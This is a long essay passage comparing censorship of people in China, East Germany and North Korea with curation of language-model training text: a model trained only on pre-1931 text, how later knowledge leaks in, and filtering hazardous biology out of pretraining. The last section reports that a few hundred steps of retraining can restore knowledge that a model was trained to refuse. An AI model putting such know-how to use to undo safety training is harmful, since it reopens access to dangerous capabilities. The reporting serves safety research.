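The effects were larger among students who had known less, who had thought better of the government, or whose parents were not Communist Party members. Chen and Yang urge caution about these differences because they compared so many subgroups. Still, there is no sign that the students most favorable to the government were the hardest to influence.

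### How far the news spread

A few readers would have been enough to get around the censor if each had told several friends. Chen and Yang could measure how much the news spread because students at these universities live four to a room. When one student had learned of a censored event from foreign news, a roommate's chance of knowing about it rose by about 12 percentage points on average. The effect was larger for the most famous story, the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies. Among students who had received neither treatment, 56 percent could answer a question about it if no roommate had been treated, and 78 percent could if one had.

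People who haven't heard of an event can't ask about it, so the news spreads only if those who know bring it up. They may think that's risky or assume everyone already knows.

Chen and Yang used these rates to simulate what would happen if every student got the tool. Access alone would raise the share who could answer the Panama Papers question by 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement would raise it by another 30 points, to 98 percent. The simulation leaves out any government response, though the government would probably react to a campaign that large. Still, the results suggest that the firewall matters even though most people don't use the available ways around it. Chen and Yang note that without it, foreign newspapers could advertise in China and create the demand themselves.

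### Television from the West

By the 1980s, 85 to 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched West German television, which broadcast entertainment along with uncensored news about both countries. They shared a language with the broadcasters, so they needed only an antenna. The areas that couldn't get the signal, around Dresden in the southeast and near the Baltic coast in the northeast, became known as the "valley of the clueless".

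In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested scholars' long-held assumption that West German television undermined East Germany's communist government. They used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted by an East German research institute in the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. The institute used unmarked questionnaires and a sealed urn, and many of the answers were critical of the state.

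Comparing viewers with non-viewers directly would be misleading, because people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. In the Dresden district, 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television. In the seven other districts surveyed, where reception was generally good, the figure was 2 percent. The simplest version of their estimate is:

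effect of watching = (average support in the seven districts − average support in Dresden) / (share who watched in the seven districts − share who watched in Dresden)

The division is needed because the signal didn't change everyone's habits. Some people in Dresden watched anyway, so the difference in support between places understates the effect on people who watched only because they had the signal. For example, if the signal led two thirds of people to watch who otherwise wouldn't have, and raised average support by 0.1 points, the effect of watching on them would be 0.15 points. This estimate is valid only if nothing else about Dresden made its residents more or less loyal.

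The respondents rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 4: that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, felt closely attached to East Germany, and thought political power was exercised in line with their own views. Watching West German television raised agreement with all three by about 0.2 to 0.25 points, after adjusting for personal characteristics. Kern and Hainmueller call this a rise of 11 to 15 percent, apparently counting the scale from 0 to 3. On the printed scale of 1 to 4, it is 7 to 9 percent. The effect is roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation in the regime's favor. The Chinese textbooks' effect on trust in officials was about the same size and in the same direction.

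Their explanation is escapism. East Germany offered few amusements, and an evening of West German entertainment made life there easier to bear. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Another possibility is that news about unemployment and crime put viewers off the West. Viewers reported slightly less attachment to West Germany, but the difference could be due to chance.

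People's behavior is consistent with this. East Germans who applied to emigrate could lose their jobs or be prosecuted, so applications are a good sign of serious discontent. In the Dresden district, counties without West German television reception had about 6 applications per 1,000 residents a year from 1985 to 1988, compared with fewer than 3 in counties with full or partial reception.

Officials in the town of Weissenberg reported a similar effect. Residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials asked the government to let it stay, writing that residents had become "more positive" toward the state and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate. But the leadership, whose youth squads had once torn down antennas, almost completely legalized private dishes in August 1988.

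The study's main weakness is that nearly all the respondents without reception came from one district, Dresden. Kern and Hainmueller show that Dresden was similar to the other seven districts on two dozen social and economic measures, and had voted much like them in 1946, before television. They also found a positive effect when they used 167 people from an earlier survey who lived in Greifswald, in the northeast. These checks help, but something particular to Dresden in the 1980s could still account for part of the gap.

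The result may also reflect resentment in Dresden, where people knew that nearly everyone else in the country could watch foreign television. If so, the gap comes from discontent among people who were left out as much as from contentment among viewers, and it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a government kept foreign television from everyone.

### What later studies found

*Media's Role in the Making of a Democrat* (Friehe, Müller and Neumeier, 2019) found evidence against the claim that viewers became more supportive of the government. It also used the uneven reception of West German television, but found that East Germans with access were less loyal to the socialist regime. After reunification, extremist parties of both left and right won fewer votes in places that had received the signal. Because similar natural experiments produced opposite results, it is hard to be confident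 about whether access raised or lowered loyalty, let alone by how much.

Findings on protest are more consistent. In Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), the political scientists Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern report on 2,734 protest events from September 1989 to March 1990, drawn largely from police and security records. They found that counties with West German television were no more likely to have protests than similar counties without it. Kern had reached the same conclusion in an earlier article, summarized in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff also found no evidence that an American radio station in Berlin spread the uprising of June 1953, although observers on both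 sides credited the station at the time. Social ties seem to have mattered more in spreading it.

These comparisons could miss an effect that spread quickly from viewers to everyone else, or the effect of a single decisive evening's news. On the night the Wall opened, West German news reported that its gates were "wide open" when they weren't yet. According to *Medialization in Opposing Systems* (2019), the reports drew growing crowds of East Berliners to the checkpoints, where they demanded to be let through.

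West German television may have had its most lasting influence on attitudes toward foreigners. In *Can Television Reduce Xenophobia?*, Hornuf, Rieger and Hartmann (2017) found that it made viewers friendlier toward foreigners, and that regions with reception were less likely to vote for far-right parties in national elections from 1990 to 2017. In *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany*, Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka (2026) estimate that access reduced murder, attempted murder and arson against foreigners in the early 1990s by about 1.9 crimes per 100,000 residents, more than the average rate of 1.7 across all counties.

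Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka suggest that the programs themselves changed attitudes, since West German television had almost twice as much foreign content as East German television, including travel reports. They can't test this, because every area with reception got the same programs. If they are right, viewers picked up attitudes from programs they watched for fun.

All these studies compare against the same two areas without reception, which contain 25 of the 215 counties in Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka's data, so their findings are not fully independent. If people around Dresden were more hostile to foreigners for some other reason, that difference could look like an effect of television in every study.

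Evidence from China also supports the idea that foreign media can help a government. In a survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, Huang and Yeh (2017) found in *Information from Abroad* that reading fairly positive foreign articles about other countries could improve opinions of China among people who chose to read them. Gläßel and Paula (2020) argue in *Sometimes Less Is More*, based on the East German case, that censorship may cause mass disapproval of the regime that practices it.

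### Having a source and using it

The Beijing experiment is strong evidence that censorship can be effective even when anyone can reach foreign broadcasts or blocked websites. For the access-only students, the firewall was effectively gone, but their news diet hardly changed. Media that nobody uses isn't part of anyone's input, so it doesn't lower the censor's coverage. A censor who leaves gaps may therefore control nearly as much of what people take in as one who tries to close them all, as North Korea does.

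Almost everyone in East Germany watched West German television for decades, and researchers still disagree about whether it made people more or less loyal to the regime. This evidence supports the weaker claim that heavy use of outside media doesn't guarantee that a regime loses support, particularly when people mostly watch for entertainment.

Outside sources can still weaken a censor's control. A few hours of foreign news changed the Beijing students' opinions a great deal, which suggests that their earlier views depended on not having read it. In the table, effect and durability refer to the outside source, because these studies measure what happens when censorship is lifted.

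| Measure | Students in Beijing | Viewers in East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High for news, even with free access, until students had a reason to look | Low for television |
| Leakage | Almost none from access alone; about 3 minutes of foreign news a week after encouragement | High: 85 to 90 percent watched regularly |
| Effect | Trust in the central government 1.58 points lower out of 10; more knowledge of censored events | Disputed for loyalty; none found for protest; less hostility toward foreigners |
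| Durability | At least 13 months after the payments ended | Possibly decades, for attitudes toward foreigners |
| Resistance | Little once students read the news | Unclear |

People under censorship had more outside sources than a language model has, but they often used them so little that the difference is smaller than it looks. A model in pretraining is trained on everything that passes the filter, including dissenting articles that a person could ignore. Models leave available material unread only when they use retrieval, since a system that could search the whole web reads just the few pages its searches return.

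## North Korea as the most closed human case

China's firewall had gaps that students could have used, and East Germany's government came to tolerate Western television. North Korea's government tries to close every gap, so the claim that curation controls more than any human regime does must also hold there. The UN human rights office concluded in September 2025 that "No other population is under such restrictions in today's world," according to Scoop's *DPRK* (2025).

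The conclusion comes from *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The report covers January 2014 to May 2025 and draws on interviews with 314 people who left the country in those years. OHCHR monitors North Korea from Seoul, and its staff, like most outsiders who study the country, rely heavily on people who have left.

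### Schools, media and travel

Political teaching starts early and continues into adulthood. *Political Attitudes under Repression* (Haggard and Noland, 2010) reports that compulsory education began with a year of kindergarten and ran to age 15 or 16. Nearly every child attends school, and OHCHR reports that political ideology is central to the lessons and has recently gained more weight. Adults must join an organization affiliated with the ruling Workers' Party, and everyone must attend weekly self-criticism sessions. Some of the 25 escapees interviewed for Amnesty International's *North Korea* (2026) described schools that made pupils watch public executions as part of their ideological education.

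The government controls all domestic media. Taekbin Kim's *Hallyu (Korean Wave) in North Korea* (2025) describes an official doctrine requiring every artistic work to have an ideological core that follows party policy. Radios and televisions must stay fixed to approved channels. Hardly anyone can use the internet, and the separate national network mainly serves research institutions and officials.

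By 2022, 50 to 80 percent of North Koreans owned a mobile phone, but the phones run only approved applications. They also reportedly take a screenshot every five minutes and store it where the user can't open it, according to *North Korea’s law on rejecting reactionary ideology and culture*, a guide from Daily NK, a South Korean news site with sources inside the country.

People need a permit to travel between provinces, and leaving the country without permission is a crime. During the pandemic, border guards had orders to shoot on sight. The number of North Koreans reaching South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 224 in 2025.

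### The 2020 law against foreign culture

In December 2020, the government adopted a law against "reactionary ideology and culture". The table shows the law's main penalties as amended in August 2022, based on the unofficial translation in Daily NK's *Reactionary Ideology and Culture Rejection Act* (2023). All the prison terms are terms of forced labor.

| Origin of the material | Watching or keeping it | Importing or distributing films or books | Doing so on a large scale, or organizing group viewing |
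|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 to 10 years, or more if serious | Life | No separate penalty |
| "Hostile countries" | Up to 5 years, or 5 to 10 if serious | 10 years or more | Life or death |
| Other countries, if contrary to socialism | Short-term labor, or up to 5 years if serious | 5 to 10 years | 10 years or more |

The blank for South Korea probably makes the penalties look more lenient than they are. 38 North's *Why do punishments differ when North Koreans are caught with foreign content?* (2026) counts South Korea among the hostile countries, which would make large-scale distribution of its films a capital crime.

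The law also makes families and neighbors responsible for enforcement. Parents pay a fine if they fail to discipline a child who then breaks the law, and anyone who knowingly fails to report someone watching a South Korean film faces short-term labor. Speaking or singing in a South Korean style can bring a sentence of up to two years.

Officials have often taken bribes to overlook offenses. Escapees told Amnesty International that families paid $5,000 to $10,000 to keep someone out of a labor camp. One said "everyone knows everyone watches" foreign television. OHCHR reports that enforcement has become stricter since 2020. James Heenan, who leads its work on North Korea, said in Global Issues' *DPR Korea* (2025) that the office has credible evidence of executions for distributing foreign media. Outsiders can't establish how many there have been.

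In May 2026, North Korean authorities executed two university students who had run a secret video club, according to Daily NK reports cited in Civicus Monitor's *North Korea* (2026). In August they ordered nationwide searches of students' devices, after arresting seven students in Pyongyang for developing a way around the state's internet firewall.

### How much foreign media gets in

Kim analyzed surveys, carried out from 2011 to 2020, of 1,241 people who had left North Korea within about the previous year. Before leaving, 86 percent had watched or listened to South Korean media at least once, and 46 percent had done so often. According to The Conversation's *North Korea steps up efforts to stamp out consumption of illegal foreign media*, a South Korean government survey found that over 83 percent of those who left from 2016 to 2020 had consumed foreign media of some kind.

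Foreign films have reached more North Koreans than foreign broadcasts have. North Korea Tech's *North Koreans gaining more access to foreign media, says report* (2012) states that almost half of 250 refugees and travelers interviewed in 2010 had watched foreign DVDs, while 27 percent had listened to foreign radio and 24 percent had seen foreign television. Traders brought in DVDs, and later USB sticks, from China, and people bought them at markets or borrowed them from relatives and friends. Family members who had left the country also passed on news by phone.

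Haggard and Noland surveyed 300 refugees in South Korea in November 2008 and found none of the indifference of the Beijing students. Among those who had left North Korea since 2006, most had used foreign media, and nobody reported having access and declining it. Kim's interviewees gave curiosity, dull domestic films and pressure from friends as reasons for watching, and one said that secrecy made it more fun.

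We can learn little from these surveys about the years since the new law. Closing the border cut off most smuggling, and OHCHR describes a dramatic fall in the information coming in, but people still watch banned material despite the greater risk.

### What the dramas changed

Kim compared three groups: people who had never used South Korean media, those who had used it once or twice, and those who had used it often. With each step up in use, the odds that someone had preferred a capitalist economy while living in the North were 2.55 times as high. In a hypothetical case where 75 percent of people who had never used it preferred capitalism, about 88 percent of those who had used it once or twice would. With each step, the odds of trusting state news fell by 36 percent, and the odds of rating the leader, Kim Jong Un, more favorably fell by 38 percent. These estimates adjust for age, education,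 income, trading and travel, among other things.

As in East Germany, people who already disliked the government may have watched more. Kim repeated the analysis among respondents who had seen South Korea as hostile, suspect or a rival, and most of the results held. But someone can distrust South Korea and still resent their own government, so this check doesn't settle whether the resentment or the watching came first. *North Koreans getting more foreign media than ever, study says* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) describes an earlier study, which found that outside information didn't seem to change people's ideas about their own country.

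The interviews give a better idea of how people might change their minds. Most viewers said they had at first thought the lives in the dramas were staged. Gangster films even supported the official picture of a brutal South. One man paused a drama at a scene in a grocery store, studied the goods and their prices, and concluded that South Korea's economy must be highly developed. Others came to believe what they saw after watching a program about ordinary farming villages. A censor who removed only political content would have let through both the grocery store scene and the village program.

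### Correcting for who leaves

People who leave North Korea differ from those who stay. Half of Haggard and Noland's respondents came from North Hamgyong and another 15 percent from South Hamgyong, two northeastern provinces that together hold about 23 percent of the population. Living near China makes it easier to escape and to get foreign films. People who leave may also dislike the government more, although 57 percent of respondents gave economic conditions as their main reason for leaving and 27 percent gave political freedom.

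Haggard and Noland tried to correct for this. They asked refugees to rate statements such as "Kim Jong-il's regime is improving" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and modeled how the answers varied with region, occupation, political class and other characteristics. They then put national figures for those characteristics into the model, which gave a probability P for each answer:

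projected average = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the projected approval ratings were slightly higher than the refugees' own, but the differences were within the margin of error, and none of the projected ratings exceeded 30.

The method can correct for having too many northeasterners in the sample, but not for a trait that nobody measured, such as a rebellious temperament. Some of the national figures were also guesses. Haggard and Noland used the lifetime chance of imprisonment for African Americans as the share of North Koreans who had ever been in detention, and they used the refugees' own answers as the national figure for foreign media use.

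In a telephone survey of 50 people still in the country, 49 had watched foreign content, according to The Asia Business Daily's *96% of North Korean Residents Have Watched Korean Dramas or Movies*. But people willing to discuss illegal films by phone are probably even less typical than those who leave. The surveys show that foreign media was widespread, especially near the border, but they don't give a reliable national percentage.

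### What people learn from their own lives

North Korea leaves most children with their parents, whereas the founders of the city in Plato's Republic planned to send the parents away. Many North Korean parents lived through the famine of the mid-1990s, which killed an estimated 600,000 to 1 million people. Officials can keep the famine out of textbooks, but they can't erase what parents remember or stop every conversation about it at home.

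Many North Koreans also go hungry today. OHCHR reports that over 40 percent of people are undernourished and that the state stopped providing rations to all but select groups. State propaganda has long stressed foreign hostility, but refugees who left later were less likely to accept it as an excuse. In Haggard and Noland's survey, 18 percent of those who left during the famine blamed foreign governments for the country's problems, compared with 4 percent of those who left from 2006 on. More than 95 percent of the later group mainly blamed their own government.

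People learned how the economy really worked by trading. Nearly half of the respondents had earned all their income from private business when they left, and only 4 percent had earned none that way. Among those who left after 2002, just one person said that working hard at an assigned job was the easiest way to make money. The government has restricted markets since 2020, which makes people more dependent on it without reducing their hunger.

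Fear limits how far people share these conclusions. Fewer than 45 percent of refugees in any period said people joked about the government, and only 8 percent of the latest group said people spoke freely about Kim Jong Il, the leader at the time. Still, respondents who earned more of their income from markets were more likely to report jokes. Scott Snyder of the Council on Foreign Relations reports that almost four-fifths of respondents in the study that the Los Angeles Times described named word of mouth as the most common way information spread.

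People can use their own experience to check only claims about things they encounter. A family knows whether its rations arrived, but has no way to find out whether the United States is planning an invasion.

### Official beliefs that survive

Even many people who left North Korea had accepted part of the official account. In Kim's data, 31 percent said that while living in the North they had thought state news mostly true, and another 38 percent partly true. About 39 percent rated Kim Jong Un's performance as moderately or very good. A third had seen South Korea as an enemy, a competitor or a country to be suspicious of. If people who leave are more critical than average, these beliefs are probably more common among those who stayed.

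Other evidence suggests weaker loyalty. Haggard and Noland asked 300 refugees what future they had wanted for the country while they lived there, and only one chose keeping the existing government. The Diplomat's *How Popular Is Kim Jong-un?* (2015) reports that in a later set of surveys, 63 percent of people who had left thought most North Koreans supported Kim Jong Un. They may have been right, but where criticism is dangerous, people can easily mistake their neighbors' silence for support.

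Surveys cannot show how much of this belief comes from state control, because there is no similar group of North Koreans who grew up without it. As a human benchmark, the country therefore provides better evidence about coverage and leakage than about the effect of state control on belief.

| Measure | North Korea |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly complete for schools and legal media; much lower once family, hunger and trade count as input |
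| Leakage | High before 2020: 86 percent of surveyed leavers had used South Korean media; probably lower since, but unmeasured |
| Effect | Not isolated; 31 percent of leavers had thought state news mostly true, and 39 percent rated the leader well |
| Durability | Some official beliefs lasted into adulthood despite foreign media; no measure of how long they last abroad |
| Resistance | Considerable where daily life contradicts official claims; early distrust of foreign dramas worked in the state's favor |

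## A model trained only on text from before 1931

Unlike North Korean children, a language model has no parents to tell it what the official texts leave out, so its developer can exclude unwanted material more completely. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), comes close to complete exclusion. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it only on English text published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a second model of the same design on the modern web, using the same amount of computing.

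Researchers build such historical models to study the past and to test what a model can work out for itself, not to control opinion. But a cutoff date removes more than a censor normally tries to, because it excludes every event, invention and argument of the next 95 years.

### Building the corpus

Talkie's corpus contains 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

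All of this text came from paper, so software had to transcribe it from scans. Conventional transcription software makes many mistakes. With the same amount of computing, models trained on its transcriptions reached 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning rules raised this to 70 percent. Newer transcription systems built on AI models are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts into their transcriptions of old pages.

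To remove later material, the team built a classifier that looks for anachronisms in the short word sequences of each document. Such a filter is hard to get right, because removing every apparent anachronism also removes some genuine older text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports that "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents from a collection of Polish texts that library records mostly dated to between 1800 and 1918. But "Stalin" turned out to be a surname in the press of 1914, a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953, and a transcription error had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia.

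### Measuring ignorance

Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how improbable each one was to Talkie:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

An English letter is one byte, and each extra bit of surprise means the model gave the text half the probability. Surprise rose after 1930, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, then leveled off.

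*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Talkie's base version, before post-training, averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones. A modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, had fairly similar scores across the decades, so the later descriptions aren't simply harder to predict. This is good evidence that Talkie lacks most information about the later world. It can't rule out leaks, because leaked information about a few later events would hardly change the average.

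The twin gives a more direct comparison. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests of knowledge, but many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those, the gap roughly halved. The two models performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that Talkie still lagged on some tests because its training text had transcription errors and a different mix of subjects, which would make the cutoff only one cause of the gap.

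Talkie does better than its twin on questions about its own period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) drew 866 questions from 187 texts from 1831 to 1930 and checked whether models gave the historical answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie's base version answered 44 percent of the knowledge and inference questions correctly, and its twin answered 34 percent correctly.

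### What got through

An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and about the New Deal, his program against the Depression. The 13-billion-parameter model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In one answer that Levine and colleagues published, Talkie correctly names Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists three of his laws, but gives the wrong year for two of them.

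Later text can get into the training set when a catalog misdates a modern document, or when a modern edition of an old book adds an introduction or footnotes. A filter that classifies whole documents could easily miss one modern footnote among 300 old pages.

Luo and colleagues found another cause of leaks from later text in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913. An early version could explain that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation. The likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which was cataloged under 1789, the year the series began, so its twentieth-century volumes passed the filter. The model probably learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from an annual report on American minerals that began in 1882.

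If just one token in 100,000 of Talkie's corpus came from after 1930, that would be 2.6 million tokens, about as much text as a dozen long novels. The older text contains nothing to contradict them on later facts, such as who was president in 1936.

### A modern judge

Modern influence also entered through post-training. Developers usually start this stage with modern example answers, but Levine and colleagues took theirs from old etiquette guides, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But the next step needed a judge to compare Talkie's answers, and they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They then trained Talkie on conversations between Talkie and another Claude model.

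After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion version wrote in the list format of modern web articles. A judge model can evidently pass on its preferences without adding any documents to the pretraining corpus. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as judges in future.

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building every training answer from an old document. A program rejected any answer containing a word that wasn't in the source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the". A Claude model still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked for knowledge from after 1930.

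### How well the tests detect leaks

Luo and colleagues also asked historical models directly what each event was and when it happened. Of the 2,344 events, they used the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini, could identify when the question didn't give the year. Gemini also marked the answers. To pass the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the information. The table gives the percentage of events on which each model passed. For TypewriterLM, it uses the chat version that did better on the strict standard.

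| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events: strict | Earlier events: relaxed | Later events: strict | Later events: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Talkie's 0.9 percent is about nine events out of 1,025. Even a strict score of zero doesn't show that a corpus is clean. TimeCapsuleLLM also scored zero on events from its own period, so its zero on later events is weak evidence that its corpus is clean. In an earlier run of the same test, Talkie had also correctly dated the New Deal to 1933.

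Post-training seems to have made existing leaks easier to see. Before post-training, Talkie passed the relaxed standard on 8.8 percent of earlier events and 0.3 percent of later ones. The rate for later events then tripled, but the rate for earlier events rose sixfold, so most of the increase probably comes from Talkie getting better at answering questions.

Classical Chinese is a harder case because the available collections don't give publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on text written before 1840. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Most of the resulting corpus dated from before 1644, but it contained thousands of references to emperors who reigned after 1850. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors'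 reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, its top prediction was the next name, adopted in 1851.

For the second attempt, Liu had a language model date most books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs with signs of a later date. The final corpus had 12,262 books. A search for signs of a later date that the filter hadn't used still found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

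Liu then tested the finished model, Lüshi-1840, on a history compiled in the twentieth century. Its surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Surprise was already rising in the 1820s because the court chronicles that make up much of the corpus for this dynasty stop in 1820. A model can therefore lack information about the years just before its official cutoff, since people often write about events decades later.

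Liu's best-controlled comparison used two smaller models with the same design. One trained on the 1840 corpus, and the other on that corpus plus later court records and books, which increased the amount of text by 2.7 percent. The two performed almost identically on events before 1820. The model without the additions did worse on later events, by 10 to 20 percent from the 1840s on. The small addition removed about half of the extra surprise at later events, so even a few percent of well-chosen text can undo much of a curator's effort to keep a model ignorant of a period.

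None of Liu's tests of the finished model detected the late material that the search of its corpus had found. Checking the training text can thus reveal leaks that questioning the model misses. Luo and colleagues point out that leaked social values would be especially hard to detect. Knowledge of the New Deal can be dated, but a modern attitude toward women could look like the view of an unusually progressive writer in 1910.

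### Reasoning beyond the corpus

A closed corpus would be a weaker form of control if a model could infer what was missing. Levine and colleagues tested this with Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years after Talkie's cutoff. They gave historical and modern models short programming exercises, with a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each exercise. The historical models did far worse, but they improved slowly with size and more training.

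All the correct solutions were one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small edits of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the prompt supplied the rest of the program, so Talkie needed text from outside its training data to solve the problem.

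Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names Michael Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, as a recent attempt at this kind of test. Leakage matters here because a model trained on even a few pages about relativity could seem to discover the theory when it was only recalling it. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base version of Hla's model, GPT-1900, includes some data from after 1900. Hla therefore trained a separate version without that data, then trained it further on physics texts from before 1900.

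Modern models show how large this problem can be. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did for Lorentz's. It was right 87 percent of the time when the researchers used the real names and 48 percent when they disguised them, where guessing would score about 50 percent. Even with the names disguised, it got relativity right every time because the formula revealed the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that prompts asking a modern model to pretend it is an earlier year, such as 1911, don't reliably remove later knowledge.

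So far, there is little evidence that historical models can reason their way to conclusions that their training text doesn't contain. But these models are small by current standards, so their failures are only weak evidence about what a much larger model trained on similarly restricted text could do.

### Disagreements from before 1931

Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes that Talkie's training text ends in 1930 and includes much older writing. A corpus with a cutoff date still contains the arguments of its time. Underwood and colleagues cite the example of Thomas Macaulay, a British official who promoted English education in India. An 1882 colonial government report said his support for it was decisive. In 1922, the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu wrote that Indians had founded a college for Western education well before Macaulay's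 memorandum. A model trained on text from before 1931 could learn both accounts.

Talkie may not distinguish between the views of different kinds of people from the past, though. Underwood and colleagues also asked models to write as a particular kind of person from the past. Talkie's chat version scored 32.9 out of 100 on these tasks, compared with 71.4 for the modern GPT-6 Astra. Talkie also has trouble following complicated instructions, so its low score doesn't show that it lacks these views.

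*TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a model trained on text from 1800 to 1875 preserves the period's prejudices about empire and gender, and Kocur warns that the Polish models can produce antisemitic statements. Critics of empire and of antisemitism were also in print before 1931, but neither finding shows how often the models would take the critics' side. A curator who wanted a model to know only one side would have to filter by viewpoint as well as by date.

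Talkie has no experience of the present that could reveal how old its information is, unlike North Koreans who could check official claims against their rations. Any resistance to the claims in its training text would therefore have to come from contradictions within that text.

| Measure | Historical models |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly total in pretraining; a modern model also influenced Talkie's post-training |
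| Leakage | Small but persistent, mainly through wrong dates and later additions to old books |
| Effect | Very large on facts: Talkie showed some knowledge of 53 percent of earlier events and 0.9 percent of later ones; period prejudices also appear, but how often is unclear |
| Durability | Not tested against further training on modern text; training with a modern judge changed an early version's writing style |
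| Resistance | None found; little ability so far to reason beyond the corpus |

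## Models trained without hazardous biology

A censor usually wants to remove one subject, not everything written after a certain date. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training text of language models to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon, then tested how long the models stayed ignorant of it.

The researchers were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge. A few hundred steps of retraining (a step is one adjustment of the weights) are often enough to make that knowledge accessible again. A model that had never learned the subject would have no such knowledge to recover.

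### Deleting one subject

The team built a two-stage filter. They first used a language model to extract 6,178 specialist terms from about 15,000 research papers on the subject. A simple program then searched all 410 million pretraining documents for those terms and sent any document containing at least two of them to the second stage, a small classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The whole process added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

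The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. In a test on labeled documents, the list caught 98 percent of the relevant ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The share of irrelevant documents was probably much higher in the corpus itself, because a version that removed only documents the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not took out just 0.94 percent. The strict filter therefore let little hazardous material through, but it also removed a lot of harmless science.

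O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how that text was filtered. The researchers tested them on an existing set of four-option questions about the removed subject. Many of these were too easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also made a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either version.

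| Filter | Fill-in test (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 43.0 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list only | 24.4 | 35.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 25.7 | 35.3 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did no better than chance on the fill-in test. They stayed about ten points above chance on multiple choice, probably because some of the remaining questions still contain clues to their answers. Extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same 2 points, so the filtered models' low scores weren't simply due to unfamiliarity with exams. The general tests showed no clear loss. The average fell by half a point with one filter and rose by more than a point with the other.

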